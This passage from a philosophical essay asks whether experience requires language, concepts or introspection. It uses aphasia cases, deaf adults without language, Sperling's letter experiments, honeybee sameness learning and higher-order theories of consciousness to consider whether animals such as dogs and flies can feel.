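These studies measured thought rather than experience. But S.A. could see before his illness, and afterwards he solved puzzles that required him to look closely at coloured or patterned shapes and compare them. It seems unlikely that he stopped having visual experiences when he lost his grammar. People who recovered have also described their illness. Jacques Lordat, a French professor of medicine who lost his speech in 1825, later recalled going over the ideas in a familiar Christian prayer while unable to find a single word of it.

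Feeling may also survive the loss of much of thought. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes 17 people with global aphasia, some of whom had almost normal nonverbal abilities. The worst affected had severe difficulties with thinking in general and could not communicate, except that their faces still expressed emotion. LeDoux would say that a facial expression does not prove a feeling, but it is reasonable to think that someone who felt emotions before a stroke, and still expresses them, still feels them.

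Dennett could object that people with aphasia once had language, which had already organised their brains. This objection doesn't apply to babies who have not yet learned a language. Fedorenko and colleagues cite work in which babies who cannot yet speak draw inferences and solve problems, though Kean and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how early children can reason by elimination. Almost everyone believes, without needing such experiments, that a heel prick hurts a baby. Descartes himself held that infants think in some way, so he must have counted it against animals that they cannot learn a language, not merely that they have none. The ability to learn a language would be an odd condition for experience, because whether a baby will be talking in two years seems irrelevant to whether its heel hurts now.

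Dennett, however, doubted that newborns have the required organisation, so he would not accept them as a clear case. Deaf people who grow up without a language are harder for him to set aside. Many deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and some of them have little or no access to language for years. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this lack of access harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and causes, and build up a rich knowledge of the world.

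A few deaf people have reached adulthood without language. In *A Man Without Words* (1991), the sign-language interpreter Susan Schaller describes Ildefonso, a deaf man of 27 who knew no sign language, speech or writing when she met him. He watched her intently and copied her signs before he grasped that they stood for things, and he eventually learned to sign. William James reported that another deaf man, Melville Ballard, remembered wondering, before he learned to write, how the world came into being. Wittgenstein wondered whether Ballard could be sure that he had translated his wordless thoughts into words correctly. Uncertainty about exactly what Ballard thought as a boy is reasonable, but it gives us little reason to doubt that he saw and felt things.

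Deaf people who grow up without a full language often invent gestures, as Descartes observed, so they may not lack everything that language provides. They also live among people who have language. But if they can still flinch, grieve and look for company, nobody should need a full language to feel a burn. These cases and those of aphasia make it very likely that experience does not require language.

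The cases of Ildefonso and S.A. remove one reason for denying that flies feel, but they give no reason to think that flies do. Both had human brains, with a large cortex and much else that a fly lacks, and experience could depend on any of these things.

### Verbal report as the gold standard

LeDoux's view that verbal report is the gold standard is a claim about evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warns against relying on "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates". Verbal reports have advantages. People can say whether a pain throbs or stings, and a person with blindsight can tell an experimenter that they saw nothing, even though their correct guesses suggest otherwise. A dog with the same condition could not correct an experimenter who concluded from its behavior that it had seen something.

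However, language is good evidence of experience only in some settings. In *Evaluating animal consciousness*, Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025) treat linguistic behaviour as a marker of certain conscious thoughts and emotions in humans. But they conclude that it is not strong evidence of experience on its own in nonhuman systems, because large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) can simulate human conversation.

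Researchers depend on reports to study experience, but it doesn't follow that experience requires the ability to report it. A doctor may need a biopsy to be sure that a patient has a tumour, but the tumour was there before the biopsy. Similarly, a patient who wakes during surgery while a drug keeps her muscles paralysed cannot tell anyone that she is in pain. She may tell the surgeon the next day, but if another drug has erased the memory by then, she will never report the pain, even though she felt it. Reports can also be false, as when someone claims to have a headache to get out of a dinner, and this is possible only because saying that you have a headache is different from having one.

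In *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* (Dolan, 2026), Kean similarly says that people easily mistake difficulty speaking or understanding for a loss of intellect, because we ordinarily reveal our thoughts through language. With animals, it is tempting to treat the lack of speech as a sign that they have no experience to report.

Relying on reports can also distort theories of experience. Suppose researchers compare the brains of people who say they saw a shape with those of people who say they didn't. The differences will include whatever produces the experience of seeing the shape, but also whatever people need to notice that they saw it, remember it and say so. A theory based on such comparisons may imply that animals without the brain processes for reporting have no experience, even though the experiments never separated those processes from the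 ones that produce experience.

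## Is a rich set of concepts required?

People can lose most of their language without losing their concepts. S.A., the man who failed tests of grammar, could still match words to pictures and work out the rule behind a list of numbers. So someone who accepts that experience doesn't require language can still hold that it requires concepts, and that flies have too few of them or none.

### Few concepts or none

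The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes a wide range of philosophers' views on what it takes to have a concept. On the least demanding view, a creature has the concept of food if it can tell food from other things, so a fly has it. The most demanding view requires the creature to be able to justify and defend its judgement that something is food, so a dog lacks the concept.

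In 1982, Gareth Evans proposed a standard between these extremes, known as the generality constraint. According to Evans, thinking that a cup is hot requires two separable abilities, thinking about the cup and understanding what it is for something to be hot. Someone who can also think that a stone is heavy can therefore think that the cup is heavy or that the stone is hot. Some philosophers add that a creature with a concept must be able to recognise the same thing or property on meeting it again. A frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving object may fail Evans's test if snapping is all it can do with the information. A dog does better, since it recognises its lead after a week and may look for it in the hall or in the car.

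By this standard dogs probably have some concepts and flies may have none. Chalmers says only that experience does not require a *rich* conceptual system. That could be true even if experience requires a few concepts and flies lack them. To extend his argument to flies, one must either show that a creature with no concepts could have experience or adopt a standard for concepts that flies can meet.

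### McDowell and the Kantian view

Kant wrote that intuitions without concepts are blind. John McDowell developed this thought in *Mind and World* (1994), arguing that human perception involves concepts from the start. Someone who sees a red tomato has a reason to believe that the tomato is red. McDowell thinks that a perception can be a reason for a belief only if it has conceptual content, as the belief does. On this view, a raw sensation might cause a belief but could not justify it.

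McDowell also ties concepts to the ability to give reasons. Animals lack this ability, so they cannot have perceptual experience of the kind he describes. He accepts that they share our sensibility, the capacity to be affected through the senses, so he doesn't conclude that they are unfeeling machines. But he claims that when humans use sensibility, reason is already involved.

Even if McDowell is right about justification, it is hard to see why something would have to justify a belief to be an experience. A dog's sore foot can hurt whether or not the pain gives the dog a reason to believe anything. Heck and others also dispute the premise about justification, replying that a perception without conceptual content could still support a belief by making it more probable.

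A follower of McDowell might say instead that animals have experiences, but that these differ in kind from ours because only ours are conceptual. Roskies argues against this in her doctoral dissertation, *Enzo and Me*. In later work she appeals to how people acquire concepts. A child presumably learns what red is by seeing red things. If seeing them as red already required the concept of red, seeing them couldn't explain how the child acquired it, and we would have to suppose a great many such concepts are inborn.

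### More shades than concepts

Evans asked whether we really have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Suppose someone holds two paint cards side by side, in slightly different reds that the manufacturer calls red 27 and red 29. They look different to her, although her only concept for either is red. Christopher Peacocke developed this into an argument that perception has nonconceptual content, meaning that it can represent the world in ways for which the perceiver has no concepts.

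McDowell replied that she does have a concept for each shade, which she can express by looking at a card and saying "that shade". But a concept should be usable in later thought, when the card is no longer in view. We remember colours less precisely than we can compare them side by side. If someone takes the card away and brings back a very similar one, she may be unable to tell whether the shade is the same, though she saw the first one clearly. Bill Brewer and others have answered by weakening or dropping the requirement that she recognise the shade again. Another objection is that she has to see the shade before she can pick it out as "that shade", so the concept seems to depend on the experience.

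Even if McDowell's reply succeeds, it shows only that people have a concept for every shade they see. He needs the stronger claim that they could not see the shade without the concept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and nothing about paint cards supports that claim.

The fineness of our colour vision therefore gives good reason to think that one can experience a property without having a concept of it. It gives less reason to think that flies can have experiences, because the person with the paint cards has thousands of other concepts, and her experience might depend on having some of them. Evans himself seems to have held a similar view. He thought that the information the senses deliver is nonconceptual and unconscious, and becomes conscious only when it serves as input to a system that thinks, reasons and applies concepts. On that view, a fly without such a system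 could represent a great deal about the world without experiencing any of it.

Peacocke also once held that a creature must have some concepts to have nonconceptual content. He argued in 1992 that to represent a spatial world, a creature must be able to identify places again and keep track of its own changing position, which requires at least a rudimentary concept of itself. José Luis Bermúdez replied that an animal can keep track of where it is without that concept, and Peacocke later agreed. Peacocke's original argument would in any case apply only to experiences that represent a spatial world, so it would not show that a creature needs concepts to feel warm.

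Peacocke came to think that infants and other animals provide the most important reason for believing in nonconceptual content. Given our shared ancestry, a cat looking at a brown tree in green grass probably sees much of what we see, though it lacks our concepts of trees and grass. This argument is persuasive if we already accept that cats have visual experience, but it assumes that they do, so it can't persuade someone who doubts it.

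### Seeing a thing and seeing that it is so

In *Seeing and Knowing* (1969), Fred Dretske distinguished seeing a thing from seeing that something is the case. A cat on a desk can see a tax bill without seeing that it is a tax bill, which would require the concept of a tax bill. People also see things without recognising them, as when a woman watches a man cross the road and learns later that he was her cousin. For Dretske, simply seeing a thing requires that it look different enough from its surroundings to stand out, but does not require the viewer to have any particular belief about it.

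Dretske's distinction answers a common argument against animal experience, that a dog cannot see a thermometer because it cannot see that the object is a thermometer. But the distinction gives no way to tell whether a fly sees things as the cat does or only reacts to light, because a thing can look some way only to a creature that has visual experience.

In humans, change blindness may be a case of one kind of seeing without the other. People who look at two alternating pictures with a blank between them often take a long time to notice a large difference. Some researchers conclude that they did not consciously see the part that changed. Block, in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), agrees with Dretske, who thinks they saw it but did not conceptualise it in a way that let them compare the pictures.

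### Sperling's letters

In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) investigated why people who glimpse an array of letters insist that they saw more than they can report. He showed five people cards with up to 12 letters and digits, each for a twentieth of a second. When he asked them to report the whole card, they named about 4.3 symbols correctly on average, however many it held. Showing the cards for half a second hardly increased that number.

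Sperling then asked viewers to report only one row of a card with three rows of four symbols. As soon as the card disappeared, a high, middle or low tone signalled which row to write down. Viewers could not know the row in advance, so Sperling treated each answer as a random sample of what they had available, much as an exam samples what a student knows. Multiplying the average score for a row by three gave 9.1 of the 12 symbols, more than twice as many as people could report from the whole card. The advantage faded quickly. When the tone came a second late, viewers got only 38 per cent of the row right, equivalent to between four and five symbols on the card.

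Block infers that the viewers experienced all or nearly all of the letters in enough detail to tell them apart, although they could hold only three or four in working memory, the small store that keeps information ready for use. If people must categorise what they hold in working memory, as Block thinks they probably must, then they experience more at any moment than they conceptualise or report. A tone could have given the viewers access to any row, though not to all rows at once, so Block does not claim that any letter was inaccessible.

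Critics such as Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett suggest instead that before the tone, people experience only the gist, that there are rows of letters, while the exact shapes remain in the brain unconsciously. The tone directs attention to one row and makes its shapes conscious. Block finds it hard to understand how something could look like a letter without having any particular shape. He also objects that there is no independent evidence for such detailed unconscious memory.

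The critics can point to an experiment by Sid Kouider and colleagues, who put a few rotated or flipped letters into the array. People sometimes took these for normal letters when they were in a row the tone had not picked out. Block calculates that people had only about 4.4 of the 12 symbols available in this experiment, because the display was faint and a pattern shown after it wiped out much of the memory. People also made this mistake only about 10 to 15 per cent of the time. So the experiment shows that people fill in some details, but not that they saw no particular letters in the other rows.

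In *Perception and iconic memory*, the philosopher Ian Phillips points out that all such arguments assume a person's experience of the card is the same whichever row the tone picks out. The tone comes after the card has gone, but if the brain takes a fraction of a second to settle what a person sees, a tone within that time could still affect it. People might then see the top row clearly when the tone is high and the bottom row clearly when it is low, without ever seeing all three rows clearly.

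Researchers in Amsterdam made this reply harder to defend by delaying the cue much longer. They showed people eight rectangles for a quarter of a second and later asked whether one had changed orientation. When a cue marked the relevant rectangle one second after the display vanished, people retained about seven of the eight, and when the cue came after four seconds, they still retained five. When the cue came only at the test, they retained about four. A magnetic pulse to a part of the frontal cortex involved in working memory reduced working memory but left intact the memory that the earlier cues had revealed. Block adds that when David Soto and colleagues tested memory for a pattern that people said they had not seen at all, people answered correctly only slightly more than 55 per cent of the time. Unconscious memory therefore seems too weak to explain the Amsterdam results.

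Other researchers dispute what the experiments can establish. Gross and Flombaum, in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?* (2017), reinterpret Sperling's and the Amsterdam results and reject the usual picture of successive memory stores, each smaller than the last. Stazicker, in *Partial Report is the Wrong Paradigm*, argues against using this kind of experiment to show experience without access. In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle within a decade whether experience requires access. Phillips, in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, finds that the evidence that followed, including studies designed not to rely on reports, left the question open.

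The dispute has limited bearing on whether animals have experiences. Sperling's viewers were adults who knew the alphabet, so even if Block is right, the experiments show only that people experience letters they are not conceptualising at the time. If the critics are right, people experience less detail than they think, but they still experience something. A dog or a fly that took in only the gist of a scene would also have an experience.

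### A creature that feels only hot and cold

An experience could also be much simpler than a glimpse of 12 letters. Lloyd stressed that a conscious state carries many pieces of information at once. Chalmers replied in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* that human experience is characteristically rich, but that richness need not be essential to all experience. He imagined a traumatised creature that can no longer perceive any of the distinctions people normally notice, except the one between hot and cold. He thought it would still have experience, even if that experience only ever involved one kind of information.

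There is no obvious contradiction in supposing that a creature that only ever felt hot or cold would feel something, though its feelings might be quite unlike ours and "hot" might be a poor name for one of them. Our own feelings of heat have a location, an intensity and usually some pleasantness or unpleasantness, and it is hard to imagine a feeling of heat that has none of these. Someone lying in a warm bath with their eyes shut may come closer to it, because for a moment they may be aware of little besides warmth. The remaining difficulty could be a limit of our imagination, as with Nagel's bat.

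The example is weaker evidence that a simple *system* could have experience. Chalmers's creature has lost its other abilities through trauma, so it may still have most of a complicated brain, and the person in the bath certainly does. Even the simplest living cell is a complicated piece of chemistry, and a very simple experience might similarly need a great deal of machinery. So the hot-and-cold creature supports the claim that experience needn't be rich, but it doesn't show that a thermostat, which also distinguishes hot from cold, has any experience.

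### What honeybees learn

Some insects may have more concepts than one would expect. *Same difference* (Lee, 2001) describes an experiment in which Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly into a Y-shaped maze. Each bee met a sample, such as a coloured disc, at the entrance and then chose between two arms, one of which displayed the same thing. Some bees found sugar water only if they chose the matching arm, and others only if they chose the arm that differed. Both groups learned their rule and applied it to things they had not met in training. For instance, bees that had learned to match smells could then match colours.

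Honey bees can learn a rule based on sameness and apply it to new smells and colours, which a bee that had only learned to like blue could not do. Giurfa (2021), in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, points out that a brain has to encode relations such as "same" independently of the physical features of the things being compared. For this reason, scientists associate such relations with high-level cognition and did not expect insects to learn them. The bees clearly meet the least demanding standard for having a concept, because they can tell matching pairs from pairs that differ. It is less clear that they meet Evans's standard. Applying the rule to new stimuli shows some generality, but a bee may be unable to use its grasp of sameness for anything except choosing where to fly.

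The mechanism may also be quite simple. Suppose that some cells in a bee's brain respond more weakly to something the bee has just encountered. The bee could then learn to choose the match by flying towards whatever produces the weaker response, or the non-match by flying towards whatever produces the stronger one. Since this would work for any stimulus, it could explain why bees apply the rule to new ones even if they don't think about sameness. A defender of bee concepts can reply that a simple mechanism doesn't make the ability less general, and that human concepts must also have some mechanism. Whether the bee has a concept of sameness then depends mostly on how much one requires of concepts.

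None of this would settle whether bees have experience. A supermarket till can register whether two barcodes it has never read before match, but few people think it feels anything. Forel warned in 1902 that associative memory was not enough to show consciousness in insects, and Chittka and colleagues agree that basic associative learning falls well short of showing it. Learning a relation is more impressive than learning that blue means sugar, and it may raise the probability of experience somewhat if such learning and experience go together in animals whose experience we are more confident about. But if the bees had failed, that would have been weak evidence against experience, because we have no good reason to think that smelling something requires the ability to compare smells.

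## Is introspection required?

According to higher-order theories, experience requires a creature to represent what is going on in its own mind as well as the world around it. A honeybee's ability to compare two smells would not be enough, because the smells are outside the bee. An animal might see, learn and avoid danger without feeling anything, because it would be unaware of its own seeing. This is the most serious challenge to Chalmers's second premise, because it is based on a theory of what separates the perceptions we feel from the ones we don't.

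### The distracted driver

In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong described a driver who "comes to" after being lost in thought. The driver remembers nothing of the last stretch of road but must have seen it, or the car would have crashed. In *Brute Experience* (1989), Peter Carruthers used the same example to argue about animals. His driver steers around a double-parked lorry while thinking about next summer's holiday. A passenger could correctly say that the driver saw the lorry, yet Carruthers claims that seeing it felt like nothing. If he is right, a creature can perceive something and act on it without experience, and a dog that runs around a parked lorry may not experience the lorry either.

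The driver may have experienced the road and forgotten it at once, as people forget most of their dreams, so brain damage provides clearer examples. People with blindsight can reach for and grasp objects on their blind side with about 80 per cent or more of normal accuracy. *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (Carruthers and Gennaro 2026, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) also describes D.F., a patient with damage to both temporal lobes. She could not tell which way a slot was turned, but when she posted a letter through it she angled her hand almost normally. The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale concluded that people have two largely independent visual systems, one for recognising things and one for guiding movements, and that only the first produces experience.

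Higher-order theorists hold that a felt perception differs from D.F.'s perception of the slot because the person is aware of having it. This follows the transitivity principle, that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, regard the principle as common sense, since nobody would call a pain conscious if the person were wholly unaware of being in pain. They think it also explains Nagel's phrase, because it is hard to see how there could be something it is like *for* an organism that is unaware of its own state.

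The philosopher Robert Kirk proposed a rival answer, that conscious perceptions are the ones available to belief and thought, while unconscious ones are available only to guide movement. Without any mention of self-awareness, this fits D.F., who could use what she saw of the slot to guide her hand but not to form beliefs about it. It also suits dogs, which recognise objects as well as steer around them.

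The transitivity principle is more convincing for people than for animals. Adults can usually notice their pains, so an adult who notices none probably has none. If a dog cannot notice its pains in this way, the fact that it notices none tells us very little about whether it is in pain. A higher-order theorist will reply that awareness of a pain is part of what makes it felt, rather than a way of detecting a feeling already there. That may be true, but it needs an argument beyond the fact that unnoticed pains sound odd in people.

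### How much awareness each theory requires

Armstrong, and later William Lycan, thought that people have an inner sense that scans their perceptions much as the eyes scan the world. When someone sees a tomato, one state represents red, and the inner sense produces a second state that represents *seeming* red. This second state requires no concepts, so it might be easier for animals to have. But Carruthers objected that an inner sense able to capture everything in a visual experience would have to be almost as complicated as the visual system itself. Something that complicated would have to be useful to evolve. The most plausible suggestion is that it helped the ancestors of apes understand and manipulate one another. If so, dogs may lack it, and mice and flies almost certainly do.

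Lycan later gave up the theory. He came to think paying attention to a state is enough to make it conscious, and saw little reason to think the attention represents the state. A mouse that attends to a smell might meet that condition, and perhaps a fly could too.

David Rosenthal's version replaces the inner sense with a thought, roughly "I am in such-and-such a state", which must seem to the subject to arise directly and not from evidence. This thought is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further thought, which would need another, and so on without end. Lloyd had raised this regress as an objection, but Chalmers, in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, agreed with the higher-order theorists that it does not arise. He objected instead that they describe reflective consciousness and not the more basic kind.

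Rosenthal can answer part of this complaint. In his terms, a person introspects only when the higher-order thought is itself conscious. Someone absorbed in a film is not introspecting, but on his theory they have a stream of unconscious thoughts about what they are seeing. So he can say that we do think about our experiences at the edges of the visual field, but unconsciously. Chalmers's dog is harder for him to explain, because if it lacks the concepts to monitor its experiences, it can't have even unconscious thoughts about them.

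Such a thought seems to require some concept of oneself and some concept of seeing or hurting. Weisberg and Rosenthal try to lower the requirement a little by pointing out that a few comparative concepts, such as "lighter than" and "darker than", can cover a vast range of colours. An animal would then need fewer concepts, but it would still need one that applies to mental states. It is doubtful that dogs have such a concept, more doubtful that mice do, and very hard to believe that flies do.

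Carruthers developed a third version in the 1990s, because he thought Rosenthal's would overload the brain. Someone who looks down on a city from a tower seems to experience trees, cars, roofs and people all at once, and a separate thought about each would take up a lot of brain tissue for no obvious benefit. Carruthers proposed that a perception is conscious if it is *available* to higher-order thought, even if no such thought occurs. On this view, a creature that can't have higher-order thoughts still has no conscious perceptions. In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), Carruthers wrote that it was generally agreed that cats, dogs, sheep and pigs could not have such thoughts.

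It is puzzling that an ability that isn't in use should make a perception felt. Carruthers answered that what a state represents depends partly on which systems can use it. Blind people can wear a device that turns camera images into patterns of touch on the back. At first they feel only a tickling, but if they control the camera themselves, they come to perceive objects in front of them. In the same way, he argued, a perception of green also comes to represent *seeming* green once a system that understands experience can use it. But the blind people felt the tickling from the start, so the example shows that learning to use a state can change an experience, but not that it can produce one.

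Rosenthal objects that being disposed to become aware of something is not the same as being aware of it. A reader can become aware of their left foot at any moment, but this doesn't show that they were aware of it a minute ago. Carruthers's supporters can reply that people know many things they have never considered, such as that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. That is reasonable for knowledge, but it is less clear that someone can feel something merely by being ready to think about it.

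The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's theory, perceptual reality monitoring, probably requires less than any of these. Activity in the visual parts of the brain may come from the world, from imagination or from random noise. Lau's theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when a further mechanism treats this activity as a reliable sign of what is there now. The mechanism doesn't require a concept of experience or thoughts that begin with "I". A mouse benefits from not mistaking noise for a cat, so it may well have such a mechanism. A fly might have one too, if its brain assesses its own signals as well as responding to them. A creature could meet this condition without being able to introspect in the ordinary sense, and if Lau's theory is correct, Chalmers's second premise survives.

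### When the thought is wrong

Thoughts can be false, so someone could think they are in pain when there is no pain for the thought to be about. Rosenthal believes this happens to some dental patients, who report pain during drilling although the relevant nerves are completely destroyed. He suggests that fear, noise and vibration lead them to think they are in pain, and that this thought is enough for them to feel it. Once they learn that the nerves are dead, they feel only the vibration.

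A simpler explanation is that the patients' fear produced an ordinary pain. Expectations can relieve pain, as placebos show, and could presumably cause it too. Block also objects that a mere thought about pain should not matter to us the way pain does. Pain is awful and hard to ignore, and there is no reason to expect a thought about it to be either. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that consciousness concerns how our minds appear to us, so seeming to oneself to be in pain is enough for conscious pain.

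Higher-order theorists disagree about whether a thought about a mental state can produce experience when that state doesn't exist. Gennaro requires both the thought and the state it is about, while others accept that the thought is enough. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, describes "non-relational" models on which the higher-order state determines what an experience is like. Berger and Brown, in *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, reply to several objections by rejecting the assumption that consciousness is a feature of mental states a person actually has.

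These answers have very different implications for animals. If the thought is enough, whether a dog is in pain depends entirely on whether it thinks it is, and whatever else happens between its injured paw and its limp is irrelevant. If the thought must have a real target, the state caused by the injury contributes to the pain. It is then natural to suspect that this state already includes what makes pain bad, and that the thought only lets the dog notice it. A higher-order theorist can deny this, but the case of the dentist's patients gives us no reason to.

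### Dogs, babies and simple thoughts

Critics have long complained that higher-order theories rule out experience in dogs and babies. Researchers disagree about whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences as such, so it would be surprising if most mammals could. Carruthers tried to explain away the intuition that dogs feel. He argued that imagining an animal's pain is itself an experience, so we may carelessly assume that the pain we imagine is one too. This might account for some of our confidence, but the evidence from the dog's behaviour, ancestry and brain doesn't depend on imagining its pain.

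Many higher-order theorists say that the required thoughts are simpler than critics suppose. Gennaro suggested that an animal might think "this is different from that", with "this" and "that" referring to its experiences of red and green. But it is hard to say why the thought would be about the experiences rather than the red and green things. Gennaro later proposed that animals have a simple concept of seeing. But a creature can understand seeing merely as having one's eyes pointed at something, without attributing a mental state to anyone. A concept of seeing as a mental state would be enough for the theory, but it is less plausible that most animals have it.

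Robert Van Gulick suggested that the self-representation could be implicit in how an experience affects an animal's other states and its behaviour. This makes the requirement easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Any creature that drinks when it needs water implicitly represents its own thirst, in the sense that its drinking carries information about that thirst. Flies would therefore meet the requirement, and so would much simpler creatures.

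If a higher-order theory sets a requirement strict enough to separate conscious from unconscious states in adults, it may exclude babies, but a looser requirement may not exclude anything with a nervous system. Birch calls a related problem the "dilemma of demandingness", and Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos discuss it in *HOTT and heavy* (2024), which applies higher-order thought theory to animals. Dogs could meet a requirement in between that flies don't, but a defender of the theory needs a reason to choose it besides getting the answers we wanted.

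If experience requires thinking about one's own mind, then a heel prick probably doesn't hurt newborn babies, who show little sign of such thinking. It is more reasonable to reject that requirement than to doubt their pain. Looser versions, which require only that a brain check its own signals in some simple way, avoid this objection because a baby's brain may well do that.

### Animals that decline to answer

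Experiments on metacognition could help show which animals represent anything about their own minds. Suppose a rat earns a large reward for judging correctly whether a light is bright or dim, and nothing for a mistake. It can also skip the trial and take a small, certain reward. If it mainly skips the trials it would probably get wrong, it may be sensitive to its own uncertainty. Other experiments measure signs of confidence, such as how long an animal will wait for a reward before giving up.

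Researchers have studied metacognition in monkeys (Hampton, 2001), rats (Foote and Crystal, 2007) and honeybees (Perry and Barron, 2013), and confidence in rats (Kepecs and colleagues, 2008). If such experiments show higher-order thought, it is far more widespread than Carruthers supposed, but they may show something much simpler.

The usual alternative explanation is associative. A rat could learn that choosing "bright" or "dim" is seldom rewarded when the light is middling, while skipping always earns a small reward. It would then skip middling lights for the same reason that it presses one lever for bright lights and another for dim ones, without monitoring its own certainty. An experimenter can make this explanation less plausible by having the animal decide whether to take a memory test before it sees the possible answers, so that there is no middling stimulus to avoid. Even then, the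 animal might respond to the strength of a memory without thinking about the memory.

When a fingerprint match is poor, a phone also makes no decision and prompts its owner to try again, but few people would infer that it thinks about its own mind. Passing a metacognition test is therefore some evidence that an animal meets a loose requirement such as Lau's, but much weaker evidence that it has the thoughts Rosenthal describes. Failing one would not show that an animal feels nothing, because it might feel uncertain and still not learn to use the skip option.

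Gennaro adds evidence that animals understand the minds of others. Rhesus monkeys competing for food seem to take account of what a rival can see or hear, and when another bird has watched a scrub jay hide food, the jay returns alone and hides it somewhere else. Carruthers argues that such results can nearly always be explained without supposing that animals think about minds. A jay might simply tend to move food after another bird has been close by. Learning whether the jay also thinks about minds would tell us little about whether it can taste the food.

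In *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, Rosenthal (2025) agrees with Dennett that researchers should start with the best theory of human consciousness and then work out which animals it applies to. But he rejects Dennett's conclusion that animals probably never have conscious states, and thinks higher-order thought theory can help to identify which of their states are likely to be conscious. He proposes experiments that could show that some animals have conscious states, based on the fact that people sometimes respond to a change in a scene without being aware of the change. This is only a proposal so far, but it shows that a higher-order theorist need not deny that animals have experiences.

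### The prefrontal cortex

Some higher-order theorists place the higher-order representations in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They predict that disrupting it should change what people experience without making them worse at perceptual tasks. In 2006 Lau and Richard Passingham found conditions in which people's reports of what they saw got worse, although they could tell shapes and other stimuli apart just as well. The difference in reports was associated with activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues disrupted that part with magnetic pulses, which impaired people's awareness of their own seeing but not their performance.

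The theory predicts these results, but a first-order theorist can explain them too. People in such experiments have to judge how well they saw something, and disrupting the prefrontal cortex could make them worse at this judgment without changing the experience itself.

Evidence from brain damage suggests that experience doesn't depend on the prefrontal cortex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order theories, people keep having experiences even after extensive prefrontal damage, including lobotomies, whereas damage to specific parts of the visual cortex can cause blindness or remove the ability to see motion. People absorbed in a film also have widespread brain activity, but little of it is in the prefrontal cortex. Defenders of the prefrontal theory dispute these conclusions, and what is left of a damaged area might still be enough to support experience.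 They can also cite hallucinations that sometimes occur when parts of the prefrontal cortex are stimulated. But this doesn't show that experience takes place there, since pressing on a closed eye can also make people see spots of light.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) reports a large experiment designed to test two other theories. It failed to confirm a prediction about the prefrontal cortex that some higher-order theorists also make, because they think this area supplies the *content* of visual experience, such as which face or object a person sees. The failure counts against their view, but not against theories on which sensory areas supply the content and the prefrontal cortex only makes it conscious. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human skull,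 likewise finds them broadly consistent with the view that the brain activity behind perceptual experience is in sensory areas beyond the primary ones.

So the evidence has weakened one form of the theory without refuting the others. Gennaro never accepted that the higher-order thoughts behind ordinary experience must occur in the prefrontal cortex, and looks for them in several other areas. If experience did require a well-developed prefrontal cortex, most animals would lack experience, and even human infants might. But if it requires only that one part of the brain represent another part's activity, we cannot tell from anatomy alone whether mice or flies have it.

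### Carruthers changes his mind

Carruthers has since abandoned the argument of "Brute Experience", which directly conflicts with Chalmers's. He thought that a perception is conscious if its owner can consciously think about what it presents, and that a thought is conscious if its owner can think about it in turn. The driver's perception of the lorry failed this test because it guided his steering without reaching his conscious thoughts. Carruthers assumed that nobody would seriously claim that dogs, cats, sheep, cattle, pigs or chickens consciously think things to themselves, so he concluded that these animals feel nothing, not even pain.

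He also considered a condition much like Chalmers's, that a state is conscious if it is available to the organism as a whole. He rejected it because earthworms and slugs would then have conscious experiences, while the distracted driver would not. Defenders of the condition need to answer the objection about the driver, but the objection about worms assumes that they have no experience, which Chalmers would question. *Peter Carruthers and brute experience* (2004) criticizes the argument for leaving several of its premises undefended.

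The step from sight to pain is particularly weak. Carruthers admitted that there are no uncontroversial human examples of unfelt pain. His best example was a soldier who jerks his hand from a red-hot gun barrel during a battle and feels nothing, and he conceded that this might be a reflex. We know of nobody who nurses an injured leg for days without ever feeling the pain, as his account implies a limping dog does.

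In 2005 Carruthers was defending his dispositional theory and still thought that few animals have experience, but he had come to think this less important. He argued in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* that experience may have almost no function even in human thinking, so animals without it would not be radically different from us. He then gave up higher-order theories altogether. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) he adopted global workspace theory, on which people experience what their brains broadcast to many systems at once, and argued that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals have experience.

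Carruthers summarised his first argument for this in The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*. An experience can be faint, like the sight of a vague shape in the mist, but it is definitely like something to see the shape. So a state either is an experience or it isn't. In people, he says, broadcasting is also all-or-nothing. But the systems that receive the broadcast differ from species to species, and animals resemble us more in some respects than in others. Nothing in our concept of experience determines how much resemblance is enough, so any boundary we drew would be a choice rather than a discovery. Carruthers thinks we lose nothing by accepting this, because once we knew everything about how a monkey's or a honeybee's mind works, there would be nothing left to find out.

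The second argument, in The Brains Blog's *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*, concerns what it means to ask whether a monkey has a state like *this*, where "this" refers to an experience of one's own. Carruthers compares the question to asking whether another neighbourhood is of the same sort as one that a person likes without being able to say exactly why. The other neighbourhood counts as the same sort if someone with the same dispositions would judge that it is. To apply this test to a monkey, we would have to imagine the monkey judging its own states with our dispositions. But a monkey that could do so would have a very different mind, so learning about it would not answer our question about the actual monkey.

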